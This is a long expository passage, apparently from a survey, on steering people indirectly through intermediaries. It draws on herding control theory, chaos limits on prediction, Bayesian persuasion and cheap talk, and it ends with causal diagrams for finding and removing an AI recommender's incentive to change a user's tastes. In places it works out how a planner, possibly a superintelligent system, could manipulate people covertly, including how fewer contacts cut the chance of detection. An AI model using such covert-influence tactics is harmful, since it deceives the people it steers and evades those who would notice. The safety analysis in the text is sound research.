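The targets described so far always run away from the herder, but real animals sometimes approach it. In *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem*, Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud (2026) simulated groups of 46 animals in which each animal either fled from a moving "transporter" or followed it. The usual method, herding alone, succeeded only when every animal fled, because any follower kept coming after the transporter and it couldn't stay behind the group. A transporter that only led brought the followers to the destination and left the rest behind.

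The solution is a simple feedback rule. If the nearest animal is getting closer, the transporter walks to the destination and lets the animal follow. Otherwise it herds. With this rule, the transporter delivered every animal, whatever the mixture of fleeing and following animals. When each animal also had up to about a 1% chance of switching between fleeing and following at every time step, the transporter still finished within the limit of 6,000 steps. It succeeded even when animals switched every other step on average, though it sometimes took much longer.

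The transporter doesn't need to know why an animal follows. Strömbom and colleagues mention seabirds that mob drones, which a drone could perhaps lead away because they are trying to chase it off. A human planner can use opposition in the same way. If Tess reliably does the opposite of what Ivan recommends, Paul can get a yes from Tess by asking Ivan to argue for a no.

Small groups of sheep are especially erratic, which is why sheepdog trials use them. Chakrabortty and Bhamla (2024), in *Controlling noisy herds*, analysed 21 videos of such trials and modelled how up to five sheep turn in response to a dog. In the model, a sheep reacts to one influence at a time, switching unpredictably between copying another sheep, responding to the dog and turning for no reason. "Light" sheep respond to a dog from almost any angle, so a dog can quickly get them all facing away from it. "Heavy" sheep respond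 mainly when they face the dog, which makes them harder to herd. They are easier to split into two groups, because they tend to swing from side to side together, giving the dog and its handler brief chances to separate them.

The dog succeeds here by waiting for a useful moment, without predicting when it will come. Chakrabortty and Bhamla then programmed simulated robots to behave in the same way, attending to one source at a time and switching between sources. According to Georgia Tech, where they work, guiding a group of these robots along a path under noisy conditions took less effort than guiding robots that averaged their influences or followed fixed leaders. Being unpredictable therefore does little on its own to protect an agent from being steered, at least when the agent still responds to the planner in a known way on average.

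### Controllability and herdability

A shepherd needs every sheep in the pen but doesn't care where in it each one stands. *Herdable Systems Over Signed, Directed Graphs* (Ruf, Egerstedt and Shamma, 2018) turns this observation into a general definition. In its example of an election campaign, the state of the system is the share of each community that will vote for a candidate, and the input is advertising. The campaign wins if it gets every share above one half, and it doesn't have to reach a specific share in each community.

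They consider systems in which the rate of change of the state x is Ax + Bu. The matrix A describes how the parts of the system influence one another, u is the planner's input, and B describes which parts the input reaches directly. Such a system is controllable if, from any starting state, some input brings it to any state the planner chooses in a finite time. It is completely herdable if, from any starting state and for any threshold d ≥ 0, some input brings every component of x to at least d at some finite time. Lama and di Bernardo point out that this sense of "herdable" is related to the one in the shepherding model but different from it.

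A hub with two identical followers shows the difference. The planner drives the hub's value h, and each follower moves towards the hub at a rate equal to the gap between them:

dh/dt = u

dx₁/dt = h − x₁

dx₂/dt = h − x₂

Subtracting the last equation from the one before it gives d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(x₁ − x₂). The input u doesn't appear in this equation, so the planner can't influence the difference between the followers. If they start out equal, they stay equal, so the planner can never move them from zero to different values, such as 3 and 5. The system therefore isn't controllable.

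But suppose the planner only wants both followers above 10. It can quickly raise the hub to 20 and hold it there. Each follower's value is then 20(1 − e^−t), which passes 10 after about 0.7 units of time. The system is herdable because the planner can push both followers past any higher threshold by raising the hub further.

Starting from zero, the states a planner can reach are the combinations of the columns of the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …], which has as many terms as the system has components. Ruf and colleagues proved that a system is completely herdable exactly when some combination of these columns has only positive entries. In this example, with the hub listed first, the columns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −1). Every combination has the form (a, b, b), so the planner can reach only a plane within the three-dimensional space. The system is still completely herdable, because the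 first two columns add up to (1, 1, 1).

*Herding Positive, Complex Networks* (2018), by the same researchers, compared the input needed for herding and for full control in 24 networks, including friendships, airports and a power grid. The researchers assumed that every link pulls its endpoints in the same direction. The planner can then herd the whole network if there is a path to every member from somewhere the planner has input. Herding required input at fewer places than full control in 15 of the networks, and at the same number in the other nine. In the grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 nodes, full control requires input at about 570 nodes and herding requires it at one. The calculation uses a simplified model of influence on the map of connections, not the physics of electricity, so the result doesn't mean that somebody could take over the grid from a single substation.

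They also found that a network tends to be easiest to herd from its hubs. Earlier studies of controllability had favoured less connected nodes, because a hub moves its neighbours together and so can't set them to different values. That doesn't matter to a planner who only wants every member to pass a threshold.

### When one follower moves the other way

Herding can fail even in a tiny network if the links differ in sign. Suppose one input raises x₁ and lowers x₂. The planner can push either above a high threshold, but never both at once, because raising one lowers the other. In social-network terms, Ruf and colleagues write, "it is not possible to simultaneously convince an enemy and a friend."

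They work out how much the planner can still do in a network that branches out from one input without rejoining. At each distance from the input, the planner can independently choose to raise either all the members who respond positively or all those who respond negatively. In their six-member example, the planner can herd three members at a time, while an earlier theory of exact control gives it only two. Ruf, Egerstedt and Shamma (2019), in *Herdability of Linear Systems Based on Sign Patterns and Graph Structures*, extended this work on how the pattern of signs determines what a planner can herd. *Structural sign herdability of linear time-invariant systems* (2025) also considers the strength of the links and describes recent work on networks whose signs change over time.

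The obstacle disappears if the planner can send the two followers different signals. A politician who speaks on national television has to choose between the enemy and the friend, but can avoid that choice by sending each voter a private message or reaching each group through a different intermediary.

Paul loses precision by going through Ivan, but he only needs Tess to vote yes, whether with enthusiasm or with reservations. If he needed her to hold a particular opinion with a particular strength, an intermediary who stressed the wrong argument could spoil the plan. Many of the outcomes a planner might want from people, such as a sale, a signature or a majority, also depend only on reaching a threshold, so indirect control can be quite imprecise and still be enough.

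However, the mathematical definition makes the planner's task easier in some ways than it would be in practice. It puts no limit on the size of the input, although a real audience eventually stops paying attention. It also lets the state grow past any threshold, although a candidate's share of the vote can't exceed 100%. Finally, it requires the state to be above the threshold only at one moment, which is enough to win an election but not to keep a population loyal.

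### How far ahead a planner can see

A planner may know which way to push without knowing what will happen as a result. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no amount of intelligence removes this problem, because some systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. Every measurement has some error, and quantum physics limits how small that error can be.

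The argument becomes clearer with a formula. Suppose a planner measures the present state with error δ, the error grows at rate λ, and the planner can tolerate an error of at most Δ. After a time t the error is δe^(λt). Setting this equal to Δ and solving for t gives the horizon beyond which the forecast is no use:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. If errors double every day, λ is ln 2 per day, and a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by ln(1000)/ln 2, or about ten days. A measurement a million times more precise extends it by about twenty. Weather forecasts have a similar problem. Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than guessing from historical averages for the same place.

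Tolerating more error helps just as little, because Δ is inside the same logarithm. A planner that accepts a thousand times more error also gains only ten days. Settling for a threshold instead of an exact state, as in herding, makes a target easier to hit, but in a chaotic system it doesn't let the planner aim much further ahead in time.

Heninger and Johnson apply this to manipulation. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or quite regularly, and it is not known whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. If so, precise, long-term control over a person would be harder even for a superintelligent system.

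How much this limit protects people depends on what the planner has to predict. Most people can predict that a friend will go to work next Thursday, even though nobody can predict her exact words. Heninger and Johnson themselves accept that some chaotic systems have predictable statistics even though their details are unpredictable, while in others the statistics drift unpredictably too. A commenter on their essay objected that people of ordinary intelligence already manipulate each other all the time, so a limit on prediction would do little to stop a smarter and faster agent. The chaos argument is strongest against a planner who acts once and waits years for the result, as the Simurgh and Seldon do in the stories above. This is open-loop steering, in which the planner acts without correcting course, so every error in the original forecast keeps growing.

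### Watching and correcting

Other readers replied to Heninger and Johnson that a planner doesn't have to forecast the whole path. We handle the weather partly by predicting it and partly by building roofs. One reader wrote that a good pinball player avoids the chaotic parts of the table and keeps the ball where she can still act on it. Another pointed out that sensitivity to small causes can also help the planner, since a very weak push at the right moment can have a large effect.

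Feedback lets a planner steer a system with much less precise measurements. Suppose errors double daily and the planner wants to keep the system on course for 30 days. If it acts only once, the initial error grows by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion, so its measurement error can be at most about a billionth of the error it can tolerate. If it measures and corrects every day, the error only doubles between corrections, so its measurement error can be as large as half the tolerated error. This assumes that the planner can fully correct each day's error.

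di Bernardo reports a similar advantage for indirect control without chaos. In one model, leaders steer a population of followers by repelling them. The controller can calculate in advance where the leaders should stand and send them there, or it can also watch the followers and keep adjusting the leaders' positions. When something disturbed the system, watching the followers reduced the remaining error by up to 90%.

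Feedback, though, requires the planner to be able to keep acting on the target and to keep observing it, or something that reveals its state. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that if a person's mind is chaotic enough to need constant steering, a nature retreat might be enough to remove the influence.

Access also gives people more chances to notice the planner. If each contact carries an independent 2% chance of detection, 30 daily contacts add up to a 45% chance. A planner whose measurements are a thousand times finer than those of a planner who corrects daily can wait about eleven days between corrections. It then makes only three contacts in the month, and its risk of detection is about 6%. Better prediction could therefore make the planner much harder to detect, even though it adds little time to the forecast.

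These figures are only an illustration, and the 2% is the least certain. People who get an unexpected phone call every day will probably start to wonder about it. An app they already open every day gives the planner access to them, and another message there looks like all the others.

A planner can also leave corrections to an intermediary. One commenter suggested that a small intervention could have a lasting effect if it created something that repairs itself and keeps working towards the planner's goal. The herders in the shepherding model do roughly this, since they keep observing and correcting after the engineer has left. The planner then has fewer contacts to explain, but the herders must still stay near the targets, where somebody can see them.

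### Where people differ from sheep

*Multi-Robot Cooperative Herding through Backstepping Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the evaders in herding problems as typically "passive" and "stimulus-driven". This description fits a point that moves away from other points better than it fits people, and the differences affect how far the results apply to people.

People learn, but a target in the basic shepherding model responds to the thousandth push exactly as it did to the first. Even animals can get used to a robot and stop running from it, as Strömbom and colleagues note. They suggest that switching between leading and herding might delay this by making the robot less predictable, but they didn't simulate it. Lama and colleagues also leave memory and learning to future work. A person who has fallen for a trick may respond differently to everything that resembles it, so the planner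 would need to keep relearning how its target responds.

People also talk to one another. The targets in Lama and di Bernardo's model ignore each other, and Chakrabortty and Bhamla's sheep can only copy the direction another sheep is facing. Neither kind of agent can warn others about the herder. If Tess tells the rest of the committee that Ivan has been repeating Paul's arguments, people Paul has never approached may become harder to influence. Talk can also help the planner, because rumours travel along the same connections as warnings, and a network is easiest to herd when everybody influences their neighbours in the same direction.

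People also resist on purpose. Strömbom's animals switch between following and fleeing at random, not to spoil the transporter's plan, so a patient transporter can wait them out. A person can pretend to go along and then refuse at the vote, which corrupts the measurements that feedback depends on. The commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay who suggested the self-repairing intervention also noted that rivals with much less intelligence than the planner can cancel its interventions if they observe and correct faster than it does. The commenter added that agents who base decisions on trustworthy random numbers would be harder to steer. Whether these defences would hold depends on how large the planner's advantage is, and none of the herding models covers such a contest.

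Lama and colleagues suggest that influencers who target particular followers might work somewhat like herders who pick out particular targets. Their results come from equations and simulations, and they say experiments would be needed to confirm this idea.

The intermediaries in these models are also unrealistic. A herder has no interests of its own and acts on exactly what it sees. Ivan can bargain or back out, and he may leave out the parts of Paul's argument that he dislikes, so Tess never hears them.

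## Game theory: messages and incentives passed through other people

Game theory studies agents who, unlike the herders and targets of control theory, have aims of their own. Each picks its best action given what it expects the others to do. Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence such an agent: change its incentives, make an outcome easier for it to achieve, or give it information. Game theorists have worked out in detail how much a planner can achieve with information and incentives, including when a third party passes them on.

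### Persuading a judge who reasons correctly

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) gives the standard model of influence through information. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly, so she convicts only if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full result.

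Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with a flawed test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also points to guilt for a fraction q of innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the test then points to 30 guilty people and 70q innocent ones. The judge convicts on that result if

30 / (30 + 70q) ≥ 1/2

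which holds as long as q is at most 3/7. At q = 3/7 the test points to 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, and she convicts all 60.

The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the test and why. She still can't do better than to follow it, because a defendant it points to is 50% likely to be guilty. But she gains nothing from following it, since she decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, the same as if she acquitted everyone. Because the prosecutor hides nothing from her, this isn't manipulation under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which requires covertness.

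Her rationality limits how many convictions the planner can get. She never convicts a group in which the innocent outnumber the guilty, and only 30 people are guilty, so no test can produce more than 60 convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow state the general rule that the target's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average to her belief beforehand. The planner can choose any spread of beliefs that satisfies this rule. It can find the best one by plotting its payoff against the target's belief and drawing the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plotted payoff. Here the curve is 2μ for a belief μ up to 0.5 and flat at 1 after that, so its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.6.

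The prosecutor has an advantage only because he can't lie about the result. If he could say whatever he liked, the judge would ignore him and always acquit, as *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) points out. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this assumption is close to true in many real settings. For instance, medical researchers have to register a trial before they enrol anyone, and a school has to apply the grading policy it has announced. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a planner who can't commit in this way never gains more from communicating with a rational target than one who can.

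The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's standard for convicting. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) identifies this as a basic assumption of the model and questions whether it usually holds. If the judge's real standard were 51% instead of 50%, the test above would produce no convictions. A cautious prosecutor could design the test so that a bad result means a 60% chance of guilt, which would meet either standard but lower the conviction rate to 50%. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge knows what share of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor doesn't. His safest plan is to assume the lowest share consistent with his data.

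Real people don't update their beliefs this precisely, and experiments described later measure how much AI systems' messages actually move them.

### A chain of careless relays

Suppose the prosecutor has to send his one-word result, "guilty" or "innocent", to the judge through a chain of people. Each person mistakenly reverses the word with probability 0.1, and the judge knows this. This example isn't from Kamenica and Gentzkow, but it uses their numbers for the judge.

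Let e be the probability that the word reaches the judge reversed. With one relay, e is 0.1. Adding a relay turns e into 0.9e + 0.1(1 − e), so after n relays e = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

When the defendant is guilty, the judge now hears "guilty" with probability 1 − e. As before, she convicts only if at least half of the defendants she would convict are guilty. The conviction rate is therefore at most 2 × 0.3 × (1 − e), or 0.6(1 − e). To reach that rate, the prosecutor has to lower q, because the relays already turn some innocent results into guilty ones. He can't compensate any further once q is zero. The defendants the judge hears are "guilty" then include guilty people, who make up 0.3(1 − e) of all defendants, and innocent people, who make up 0.7e, so she convicts only if e is at most 0.3.

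| Relays | Chance the word arrives reversed | Innocent people the test can point to | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 43% | 60% |
| 1 | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% | 49% |
| 3 | 24% | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 29.5% | 2% | 42% |
| 5 | 34% | none | 0 |

The prosecutor's influence over the judge falls a little with each relay, then drops to zero at the fifth. With four relays he needs an almost perfectly honest test, and with five even a fully honest test can't make the judge 50% sure that the defendant is guilty.

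The collapse happens because the judge knows about the relays and discounts what she hears. If she believes she is hearing from the prosecutor directly, and he uses his original test, five relays lower his conviction rate only slightly. She hears "guilty" in 53% of cases and convicts each time, although only 37% of the defendants she convicts are guilty. A long chain therefore protects a target only if she knows how long it is. Otherwise, she is worse off than if the planner had spoken to her directly.

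The prosecutor can also offset errors in the chain by repeating the message. Suppose he sends the same word down the five-person chain three times, with independent errors, and a clerk tells the judge only which word arrived more often. The clerk reports the wrong word 26% of the time, which is under the 30% limit, and the conviction rate rises back to 44%. If the judge saw the three copies herself, she would convict only when all three said "guilty", and the rate would be about 18%. The clerk's summary helps the prosecutor because it keeps the judge from telling a two-to-one majority from a unanimous one. With enough copies, the rate approaches 60% with or without the clerk.

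Correcting errors along the way works even better. If each of the five relays is three people who mishear independently and pass on whatever the majority heard, each trio gets the word wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the conviction rate is 52%. Feedback gives the same advantage in control theory. But if all three people read the same garbled memo, they make the same mistake and are no better than one person.

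### Relays with aims of their own

Unlike a careless relay, an intermediary may care about the verdict. Suppose the prosecutor's report passes through a clerk who never makes mistakes but wants a conviction only if guilt is at least 75% likely. She can withhold or blur the report, but she has no evidence of her own to add. If a "guilty" result means only a 50% chance of guilt, she will always tell the judge "innocent", so the prosecutor has to improve his test until a "guilty" result means a 75% chance. Out of 100 defendants, the test then labels 30 guilty people and 10 innocent ones "guilty", which makes the conviction rate 40%. The judge now decides 90 of the 100 cases correctly instead of 70.

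Suppose there is also an assistant who wants convictions as much as the prosecutor does. If he comes after the clerk, he can relabel some "innocent" reports as "guilty" until the judge is only just willing to convict. The clerk foresees this and would rather have no convictions than convictions obtained that way, so she withholds everything and the judge acquits everyone. If the assistant comes before the clerk, he has to meet her standard, and the conviction rate returns to 40%.

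Mahzoon (2022) proved a more general version of this pattern in *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*. When the final decision is between two options, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information gets through, however long the chain is. Two intermediaries with strongly opposed preferences can block it completely. Anyone farther from the decision-maker than the pivotal intermediary has to accommodate her, so a company's chief executive gains most by choosing the right vice president to report to her. A seminar abstract with the same title suggests that one natural strategy for the planner is to persuade the least persuadable person in the hierarchy.

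Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, found that a planner who can commit to a test never gains from going through one mediator instead of speaking directly. The mediator only reduces the planner's options, by ruling out tests whose results the mediator would want to blur. But if the planner already has to go through one mediator, adding a second can help. The first may want to blur the message but decide not to because the second would then blur it even more.

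So the number of intermediaries is a poor guide to how much a planner loses by using them. A hundred accurate relays who all want convictions would leave the conviction rate at 60%. A single clerk with a higher standard would lower it more than four careless relays who each make mistakes 10% of the time. Anyone who wants to protect the judge would do better to choose one independent person close to her than to add more intermediaries.

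But that person has to stay independent. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank that usually follows its announced reporting rule but sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants, and firms can't tell which has happened. In the prosecutor's case, suppose the laboratory follows the announced test with probability c and otherwise reports "guilty" on his orders. If c is at least 4/7, he can still get convictions in 60% of cases by announcing a stricter test. Below that, the laboratory reports too many innocent people as guilty, and the judge stops convicting. A laboratory that is corrupt 40% of the time is therefore as useful to him as an honest one, and judges who check only the announced test will think the laboratory has improved.

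### Blame

None of these intermediaries helped the prosecutor do better than he could have by speaking to the judge himself. *Peddling Influence through Intermediaries* (Li 2010) offers a reason to use them anyway. In its model, a government gives information to a newspaper, which tells the public. The government and the newspaper may each be objective and pass on the truth, or biased and push an agenda. The public acts on the report, later learns the truth, and revises its opinion of both.

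The government's message is less credible when it comes through the newspaper, because the newspaper might have distorted it. But if the report turns out to be false, the newspaper takes part of the blame. The second effect is stronger when the government and the newspaper may share the same agenda, because people suspect the newspaper more once they know the report was false than while they are deciding what to do, when it might still be true. A biased government therefore lies more when it uses a possibly biased newspaper than when it speaks for itself.

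Whether a biased government speaks through a newspaper depends on how much it cares about its reputation. One that cares very little speaks directly, because it wants the extra credibility and doesn't mind the blame. One that cares moderately is more likely than an objective government to use a newspaper. It may prefer a newspaper with a reputation for bias, since one that everyone trusts takes hardly any blame. Li also found that if the newspaper has more to lose by lying, the government becomes more truthful too. A regulator that can't reach the planner can therefore influence it by holding intermediaries accountable for what they repeat.

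### When an intermediary improves communication

The prosecutor could commit to a test, but most people who want to influence somebody can only talk. Economists call this cheap talk, because lying carries no penalty. An intermediary can make cheap talk more informative, even if he has his own bias.

Suppose Tess has to set a budget between 0 and 1 and wants it to match what a project needs. Only Paul knows the need, which is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and he always wants the budget to be 0.3 more than the need. If he talks to Tess directly, she learns nothing. If she believed him when he said the need was low, she would set a budget so low that he would never say it. So she ignores him and picks 0.5.

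Now Paul has to go through Ivan, who wants 0.1 less than the project needs. Formulas in Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada's *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) give this solution for these numbers. Paul says "low" if the need is below 0.2 and "high" otherwise. Ivan always passes on "low" but changes "high" to "low" with probability 3/8. The need averages 0.4 when Tess hears "low" and 0.6 when she hears "high", so she sets those budgets.

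Nobody can do better by changing strategy. When Ivan hears "high", he expects a need of 0.6 and wants a budget of 0.5, which is halfway between the two budgets, so he is willing to randomise. Paul also wants 0.5 when the need is 0.2, so he prefers a budget of 0.4 when the need is lower and 0.6 when it is higher. Because Ivan sometimes changes "high" to "low", "low" no longer leads to a tiny budget, and Paul is willing to say it when it is true. Tess's average squared error falls modestly, from 0.083 to 0.073, and Paul's average squared distance from the budget he wants falls by the same amount.

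The improvement depends on Ivan acting at random. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) show that if nobody randomises, an intermediary can't improve communication, a more biased intermediary supports fewer outcomes, and the order of intermediaries in the chain makes no difference. None of these conclusions holds once people randomise. A little uncertainty about exactly how biased Ivan is has nearly the same effect as deliberate randomising.

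Ivanov's *Communication via a strategic mediator* (2010) proves that for any bias between an expert and the person he advises, some self-interested mediator serves that person as well as the best possible neutral one would. His *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk* (2014) gives a condition under which a mediator helps even though direct talk would be useless, as in Paul's case. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction* shows that the mediator doesn't always need the opposite bias. But these theorems show only that a suitable mediator exists, and a planner or a target would still have to find one.

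Two biased intermediaries can sometimes be made to pass on a message honestly when either one alone would distort it. In an example from Ambrus and colleagues, Paul wants Tess to give a project 0.1 more than it needs. If he speaks to her directly, he can honestly tell her whether the need is above or below 0.3, and she sets a budget of 0.65 or 0.15. If his message goes through someone who wants 0.8 more than the need, that person always says "above", and Tess learns nothing. But Paul can tell two such people at once, and Tess can set the budget at zero whenever their reports disagree, so that neither gains by lying alone. This fails if the two agree to lie together, so it protects Tess only when they can't coordinate.

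Extra routes can also help the planner. Arieli and colleagues report a result by Laclau and others on networks in which people can reply to one another. If two separate paths connect the planner to the target, he can check whether someone has distorted his message on one path and, if so, resend it on the other. He then achieves as much as he would by persuading the target directly.

### Promises that cost almost nothing

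A planner can also pay people. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) study an outsider who can influence a game only by promising payments that depend on what the players do. The players trust him to pay. He can't change the rules, forbid any move or fine anyone.

In the example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. Sharing a provider halves its speed. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff.

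| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants the two agents to use different providers. He promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast one, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4 if agent 2 chooses fast, 6 against 2 if agent 2 chooses slow). Agent 2 does better with the slow one whatever agent 1 does (4 against 3 if agent 1 chooses fast, 12 against 6 if agent 1 chooses slow). They therefore choose different providers, so neither condition is met and the outsider pays nothing.

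Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that players avoid a strategy if another is never worse and sometimes better. If agent 2 can also work out what agent 1 will do, the promise to agent 1 is enough. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to take the fast provider, so it chooses the slow one without having heard from the outsider. Agent 1 is then an intermediary, because its predictable response to the promised money changes agent 2's choice.

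They also prove a formula for the cheapest way to bring about any single outcome z:

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)]

For each player i, the bracket is what that player could gain by switching to another strategy x while the others stick to the plan. The outsider has to pay each player that much, and the total is the price. Making both agents use the fast provider costs 2, because each could gain 1 by switching. Making both use the slow one costs 8. The price is zero exactly when nobody could gain by switching alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

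Some Nash equilibria are bad for every player. Suppose Tess sits on a committee of three, and each member loses 5 if Paul's proposal passes by majority vote. A unanimous yes is a Nash equilibrium, because no single member could change the result by voting no. The formula therefore implies that Paul can get a unanimous yes without paying anything. He promises each member 6 if she votes yes and exactly one other member does too. If the other two split, Tess gets 6 − 5 = 1 by voting yes and 0 by voting no. If the other two vote the same way, her vote changes neither the result nor her payment. Voting yes is therefore never worse for her and sometimes better. The same is true for the other members, so all three vote yes and lose 5 each. Paul owes them nothing, because each member voted yes with two others instead of exactly one.

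The committee can defend itself by having all three members agree to vote no. If they trust one another, none of them gains by breaking the agreement. A secret ballot also stops Paul, because he has to see the votes to know whom to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz mainly assume that actions are observable and promises are credible, but the outsider also has to know the players' payoffs. When players have private information, he generally can't get the outcome he wants without paying. If he has a long list of acceptable outcomes, finding the cheapest way to reach one of them is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

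### Agents that learn from repeated play

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't have to believe a promise, because it can find out what happens. Theorists often describe such an agent by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by repeating the best single action throughout. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) studies how to design rules for these learners, and treats contracts and persuasion as special cases.

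A simple calculation using Monderer and Tennenholtz's game with two service providers illustrates how much the outsider would pay to steer such learners. With both promises in place, agent 1 loses at least 4 whenever it uses the slow provider, and agent 2 loses at least 1 whenever it uses the fast one. If each agent's total regret is at most R, agent 1 makes that mistake at most R/4 times and agent 2 at most R times. The outsider pays 10 only when one of them makes a mistake, so he pays at most 12.5R in total.

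Suppose R is 7√T after T rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, R is 700 and the outsider pays at most 8,750, or about 0.88 per round. Over a million rounds, he pays at most about 0.09 per round. The average cost keeps falling, but a learner can keep trying the other action occasionally for as long as play continues, so the total may keep growing and a planner with a fixed budget could eventually run out of money.

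The planner needs to see what the agents do and know their payoffs well enough to make the wrong action clearly worse. He needs to know that their regret stays low, but not how they learn. He has to pay when a condition is met early on, because that is how the agents discover the incentive, but he doesn't need a reputation for keeping promises.

Low regret doesn't protect a learner from being deceived. Suppose an agent follows a source of tips as long as the source has been right more than half the time. If a planner gives it 100 good tips and then starts lying, the agent will follow 100 false tips before the source's record drops to 50%. The agent will then have been right 100 times out of 200. If the opposite of a false tip is always right, an agent that always did the opposite of the tips would have the same score. The agent therefore has no regret, even though the planner chose exactly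 when it would be wrong. The judge in the prosecutor example, by contrast, would have considered the prosecutor's motive for being so helpful.

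## Causal diagrams: finding and removing the incentive to control people

Game theory takes a planner's aims as given, but engineers choose what an AI system is rewarded for, so they can check in advance whether that reward would give the system a reason to change people. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this with a causal diagram, a drawing of what influences what. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) builds on this by proposing a training objective that gives a system no credit for influencing people, even through someone else.

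In an example with invented numbers, Tess uses a video app that can recommend either cookery or sailing. If it recommends cookery, it gets 5 clicks. If it recommends sailing, it gets 4, but Tess also mentions the video to her friend Ivan, a keen sailor, who talks her into liking sailing. Her new taste gets the app 3 more clicks. An app trained to get as many clicks as possible therefore recommends sailing, for a total of 7, which makes Ivan an intermediary even though nobody has asked him for anything.

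### Reading an incentive from a diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes stand for the agent's decisions, some for its rewards, and the rest for other facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing directly influences another, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a reward node. The app's diagram contains these paths:

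recommendation → clicks

recommendation → Ivan's advice → Tess's preferences → clicks

recommendation → Tess's preferences → clicks

The last path allows for a video that changes Tess's tastes by itself, though neither video does so here.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more reward. To check for one, take the agent's best decision and recalculate the reward with one change: the variable X has the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an incentive if the expected reward U comes out different, given what the agent knows, and if this is true of every best decision:

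E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

The app's best decision is to recommend sailing, which earns 7. If Tess had the preferences she would have had after the cookery recommendation, sailing would earn only 4, so the app has an incentive to control her preferences. The same calculation for Ivan's advice gives 4, so the app has an incentive to control Ivan too.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows where such an incentive is possible. In a diagram with a single decision, an incentive over a variable is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a reward. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the reward, so the recalculation changes nothing. If there is a path, some choice of numbers produces the incentive. Whether a particular system has the incentive, and how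 strong it is, depends on the real numbers, which the diagram leaves out.

The requirement that the decision can affect the variable fixes a flaw in an earlier definition. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under the earlier definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. Similarly, the video app might earn more if Tess had grown up by the sea, but it has no instrumental control incentive on her childhood because no arrow leads there from its recommendation.

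*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that a formal definition of intention shares these graphical criteria. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it obtain reward. Under the working definition used here, manipulation must be intentional. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, concludes that an agent that doesn't try to influence a user's preferences isn't manipulating the user in this sense, though it may still influence them.

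Everitt and colleagues suggest a simple way to remove a recommender's incentive to change its user's tastes. Engineers could train a separate model of what the user originally liked, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. Changing Tess's tastes then doesn't increase the app's reward, so the app recommends cookery, which has 5 predicted clicks against 4 for the alternative. The predictions have to reflect the user's original tastes, so the model mustn't learn from clicks that earlier recommendations influenced.

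### Parts of the world that are hard to reward

The more obvious remedy, rewarding the app for leaving Tess with good preferences, would require somebody to write down which preferences are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence.

A reward might be hard to specify for several reasons. There may be no ethically acceptable ranking of people's political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The agent might be able to tamper with the mechanism that computes the reward. The law might forbid the agent to aim at a result, such as a particular share price. Designers might also want to keep roles separate, just as people ask judges to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

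Leaving preferences out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive to change them. The video app's reward is based only on clicks, but the app still gains by changing Tess's preferences because they affect what she clicks on.

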